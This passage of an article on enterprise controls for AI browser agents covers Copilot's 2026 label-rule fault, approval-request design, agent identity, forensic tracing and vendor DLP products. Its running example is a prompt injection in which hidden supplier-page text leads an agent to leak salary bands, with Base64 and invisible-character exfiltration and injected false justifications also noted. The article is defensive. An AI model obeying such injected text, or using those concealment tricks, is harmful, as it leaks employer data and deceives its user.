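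Microsoft's data loss prevention (DLP) rules let a company make Copilot refuse prompts that contain chosen types of data, and keep files and emails with chosen sensitivity labels out of its answers. These rules have documented gaps. The prompt rule checks the text of a prompt but not a file uploaded with it, and the label rule does not cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 2025. An excluded document can still appear among an answer's citations, so a file name containing the competitor's name might reveal what the rule was meant to protect. The label rule originally covered only files in Microsoft's cloud storage, but that gap has probably closed, because Microsoft scheduled an extension to Office files in all locations by May 2026 (*DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files*).

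### The Copilot fault of early 2026

For about four weeks in early 2026, this label rule failed for some emails, with no attacker involved. Customers first reported on January 21 that Copilot Chat was using messages labelled confidential, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). In a service notice on February 3, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders did not appear to be affected.

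The fullest timeline is in The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*. According to Microsoft's log for February 3, the company found the error and began deploying a fix within three hours of recording the problem. Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization* instead dates the start of the rollout to February 10. On February 19, Microsoft was still waiting for the fix to reach some customers, and it later announced that an update was in place worldwide. It is unclear whether the fault began on January 21 or was only noticed then, so it may have lasted longer.

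In a statement quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, Microsoft said the fault affected emails users had written themselves and gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. It added that its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact".

A summary of the manager's own sent mail is much less serious than a summary of someone else's. But a company that sets this rule has decided that Copilot should not process the messages even for people who may read them, so the data-handling policy failed even though the access policy worked. Microsoft did not answer The Stack's questions about whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries within organisations or left them.

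The customers had applied the right labels and set the right rule, but one programming error made both ineffective. A second control would have helped only if it didn't depend on the same code. For example, Office365ITPros recommends also using a setting that hides sensitive SharePoint sites from Copilot. That setting could protect the deal memo in its folder, but not a copy the manager had emailed to the finance director.

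Companies can also test their rules. Tony Redmond, who runs Office365ITPros, sent himself a confidential message about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. Copilot refused to disclose the contents, because the fix had already reached his account. An employer could repeat this test every week with a dummy message in each mail folder, since a test that used only the inbox would probably have passed while the fault lasted.

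### What an approval request should show

When a filter can't determine whether a transfer is proper, the software can ask a person. Microsoft says Copilot in Edge requires the user's input to log in and to complete the final step of saving or submitting. Chrome's agent stops at what Berschadski calls critical junctures, such as finalising a contract, making a payment or sending a mass email. Microsoft's rule would cover the supplier's questionnaire, but it would also require the manager's input for every harmless form. Google's rule would interrupt the manager less often, but submitting a questionnaire may not count as critical.

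A request that only asks whether to submit the form gives her little reason to refuse. She needs the exact data, their source, the recipient and the reason:

- **Data:** "Grade 5: 41,000–48,000; Grade 6: 47,000–56,000", in the remarks box
- **Source:** Salary portal, read at 9:10 this morning
- **Recipient:** The payroll supplier, outside the company
- **Reason:** Help text on the supplier's page asks for pay by grade. Your own request was "Fill in this form."

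The reason exposes the attack but is the hardest part to produce reliably. Ordinary software can fill in the first three lines if it tracks where data came from, as SOPGuard does. If the agent's model writes the explanation, hidden text can make it write that the supplier needs the figures for a quote. Showing the user's original words beside the data is safer because the page can't change them.

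A reviewer may miss a leak even when the software displays the exact data. A person can't read a salary table in Base64 or notice invisible characters in a link, so the software should decode such text or refuse to send it.

The approval request also has to come before the agent types. A script on the supplier's page can read the remarks box during typing and send the contents away before anyone presses "Submit", so approval at that click would come too late. SOPGuard avoids this by asking before the agent types.

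### How often people approve without reading

Older studies of warnings show that people may pay little attention to approval requests. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to an app's permissions when installing it. Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings in *Alice in Warningland* (2013). Chrome users continued past 70% of warnings about a site's security certificate, while Firefox users continued past 33%. Firefox users continued past about 10% of warnings about malware and phishing. The design and type of warning therefore seem to matter a great deal.

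Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests were presumably reasonable, so the figure doesn't measure how often users approved without reading. But someone who has approved the last 50 requests for good reasons may not look closely at the next one.

None of these figures measures office workers releasing company data, so the rate for the manager and her colleagues could be higher or lower. The figures still suggest using approval sparingly. Her employer could block the agent from sending pay by grade to any supplier and let it send headcount without asking her. The agent would then ask her only about transfers that neither rule covers.

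### Giving the agent its own identity

Because the agent uses the manager's login, the salary portal's log will show that she opened the pay table at 9:10, whether she did it or hidden text made the agent do it.

If the agent had its own identity, the portal could distinguish it from the manager. The company could issue the agent a temporary access token that names both the agent and the person it works for. A common internet standard for exchanging tokens already has a field for this. The portal could then give the agent fewer rights than the manager, such as reading pay bands but not individual salaries, and an administrator could cancel the agent's access without locking her out.

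This only helps on systems that accept such tokens, not on ordinary websites where the agent uses her cookies. It also would not stop the agent from reading pay bands it has permission to see and sending them to the supplier.

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents, and asked for comments on how to identify agents, delegate a person's authority to them and record what they do. The paper sets no requirements, but it shows that NIST still considered these questions open.

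### Finding the text that caused a transfer

Some products already separate the agent's actions in their records. According to Berschadski, Chrome marks pages that the agent opened in the background as agent actions in the browsing history and shows a work log while the agent operates. For unmanaged apps covered by Edge's DLP, Microsoft lets security staff filter activity records to show only those from the browser.

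A list of visited pages would show that the agent went from the portal to the questionnaire, but not why it sent the pay bands. To find the cause, a security team would need to work backwards:

1. Find the outgoing text, its recipient and the time the agent wrote it.
2. Trace the data to the page, file or memory from which the agent read them.
3. Recover everything in the agent's context when it decided to write the text, including the manager's request, the supplier's page and any saved memories.
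4. Search the context for text that asks for the data or redefines the task.
5. Repeat the step in a test account, with and without the suspicious passage, several times each.
6. Search other employees' sessions and memories for the same passage.

The fifth step matters because a suspicious passage may not have caused the agent's behavior. If the agent enters the bands in nine of ten runs with the help text and in none without it, that is strong evidence that the help text caused the entries. Lee and colleagues used a similar comparison to show that agents were assembling split instructions. The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence because it may not accurately reflect what influenced the agent.

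The log has to contain the page as the agent received it, because the supplier can change the page later and a screenshot won't show white text on a white background. If the agent runs on a vendor's servers, the employer may depend on that vendor for the log.

Such a log is itself a serious liability because it would contain the pay bands, the deal memo and whatever else the agent read that day. The company needs access rules and a deletion date for it. Otherwise, a security analyst who has no role in the acquisition could learn about the deal by reading the log.

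### Products that infer a task's purpose

In 2026, security companies began selling DLP designed for agents. Bedrock Data claims its Agent DLP infers the business purpose of a user's request and compares the agent's actions with that purpose and the customer's policies. According to Help Net Security's *Bedrock Data enhances AI agent governance with intent-aware DLP*, administrators write the policies in ordinary language, and the product can alert the security team, mask data or block an action.

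Bedrock also says it evaluates the whole session. If an agent discloses a name, then a date of birth and then a diagnosis, the product is supposed to recognise the combination and mask one of the details. That would address a weakness of filters that check each message alone. Recognising two payroll averages that together reveal a salary would be a harder test.

Cyberhaven says its Agentic Data Security system records prompts, tool calls, file reads and responses, connects each action to a person or system, and tracks data as agents transform it (Help Net Security, *Cyberhaven launches Agentic Data Security to track and control AI data use*). If it works as described, it would supply much of the record the security team needs.

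Neither announcement cites an independent test or gives a rate of missed leaks or false alarms. The questionnaire would also be as hard a case for these products as for Chrome's User Alignment Critic, because filling in the remarks box could appear to serve the manager's request. A buyer should ask how well the product performed against attackers who knew how it worked and adapted to it, and what share of ordinary tasks it interrupted.

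### Blocking AI browsers or managing them

The research firm Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers in December 2025. SC Media cited that advice in August 2026 when it reported on Zenity's attacks, and concluded that using any AI browser was probably unwise. The agent might save the manager an hour, but that benefit is small compared with the risk of losing the acquisition.

The main objection is that employees will use the tools anyway. In ITPro's *Are AI browsers a golden opportunity for business*, the security analysts Francis Fabrizi and Rob T. Lee argue that bans lead to more "shadow AI", or AI tools used without approval. An employee who pastes the memo into a personal chatbot account avoids the company's labels, its logs and perhaps any contract with the vendor. ITPro cites a report by the security company Netskope that almost a third of workers already use AI covertly at work,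 though that figure doesn't establish that bans are the cause.

A company can enforce part of a ban. Microsoft says that Edge can block sensitive prompts to common consumer AI tools and redirect the user to Copilot, and that companies can stop employees from opening those tools in an unprotected browser on managed Windows computers. A company can do little to stop someone from photographing the screen with a private phone. Microsoft and Google profit when companies choose a managed browser over a ban, so their assurances need testing like any other vendor's.

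The two sides disagree less about the HR manager than readers might expect from their headlines. Lee recommends pilots with users who have no access to the most sensitive data, and Fabrizi suggests switching off the agent's ability to act alone. Under that advice, someone comparing public hotel prices could try an agent now, but an HR manager with access to the salary portal and details of a secret acquisition would be among the last to get one.

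The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also gives companies reason to limit what an agent can do. It warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be as fully preventable as SQL injection, an older attack on databases. It called language models "inherently confusable" deputies, echoing Hardy's term, and advised developers to limit the harm with safeguards outside the model and to monitor for suspicious activity. Companies can still use agents under that advice, but it rules out approving one just because its model usually refuses injected instructions.
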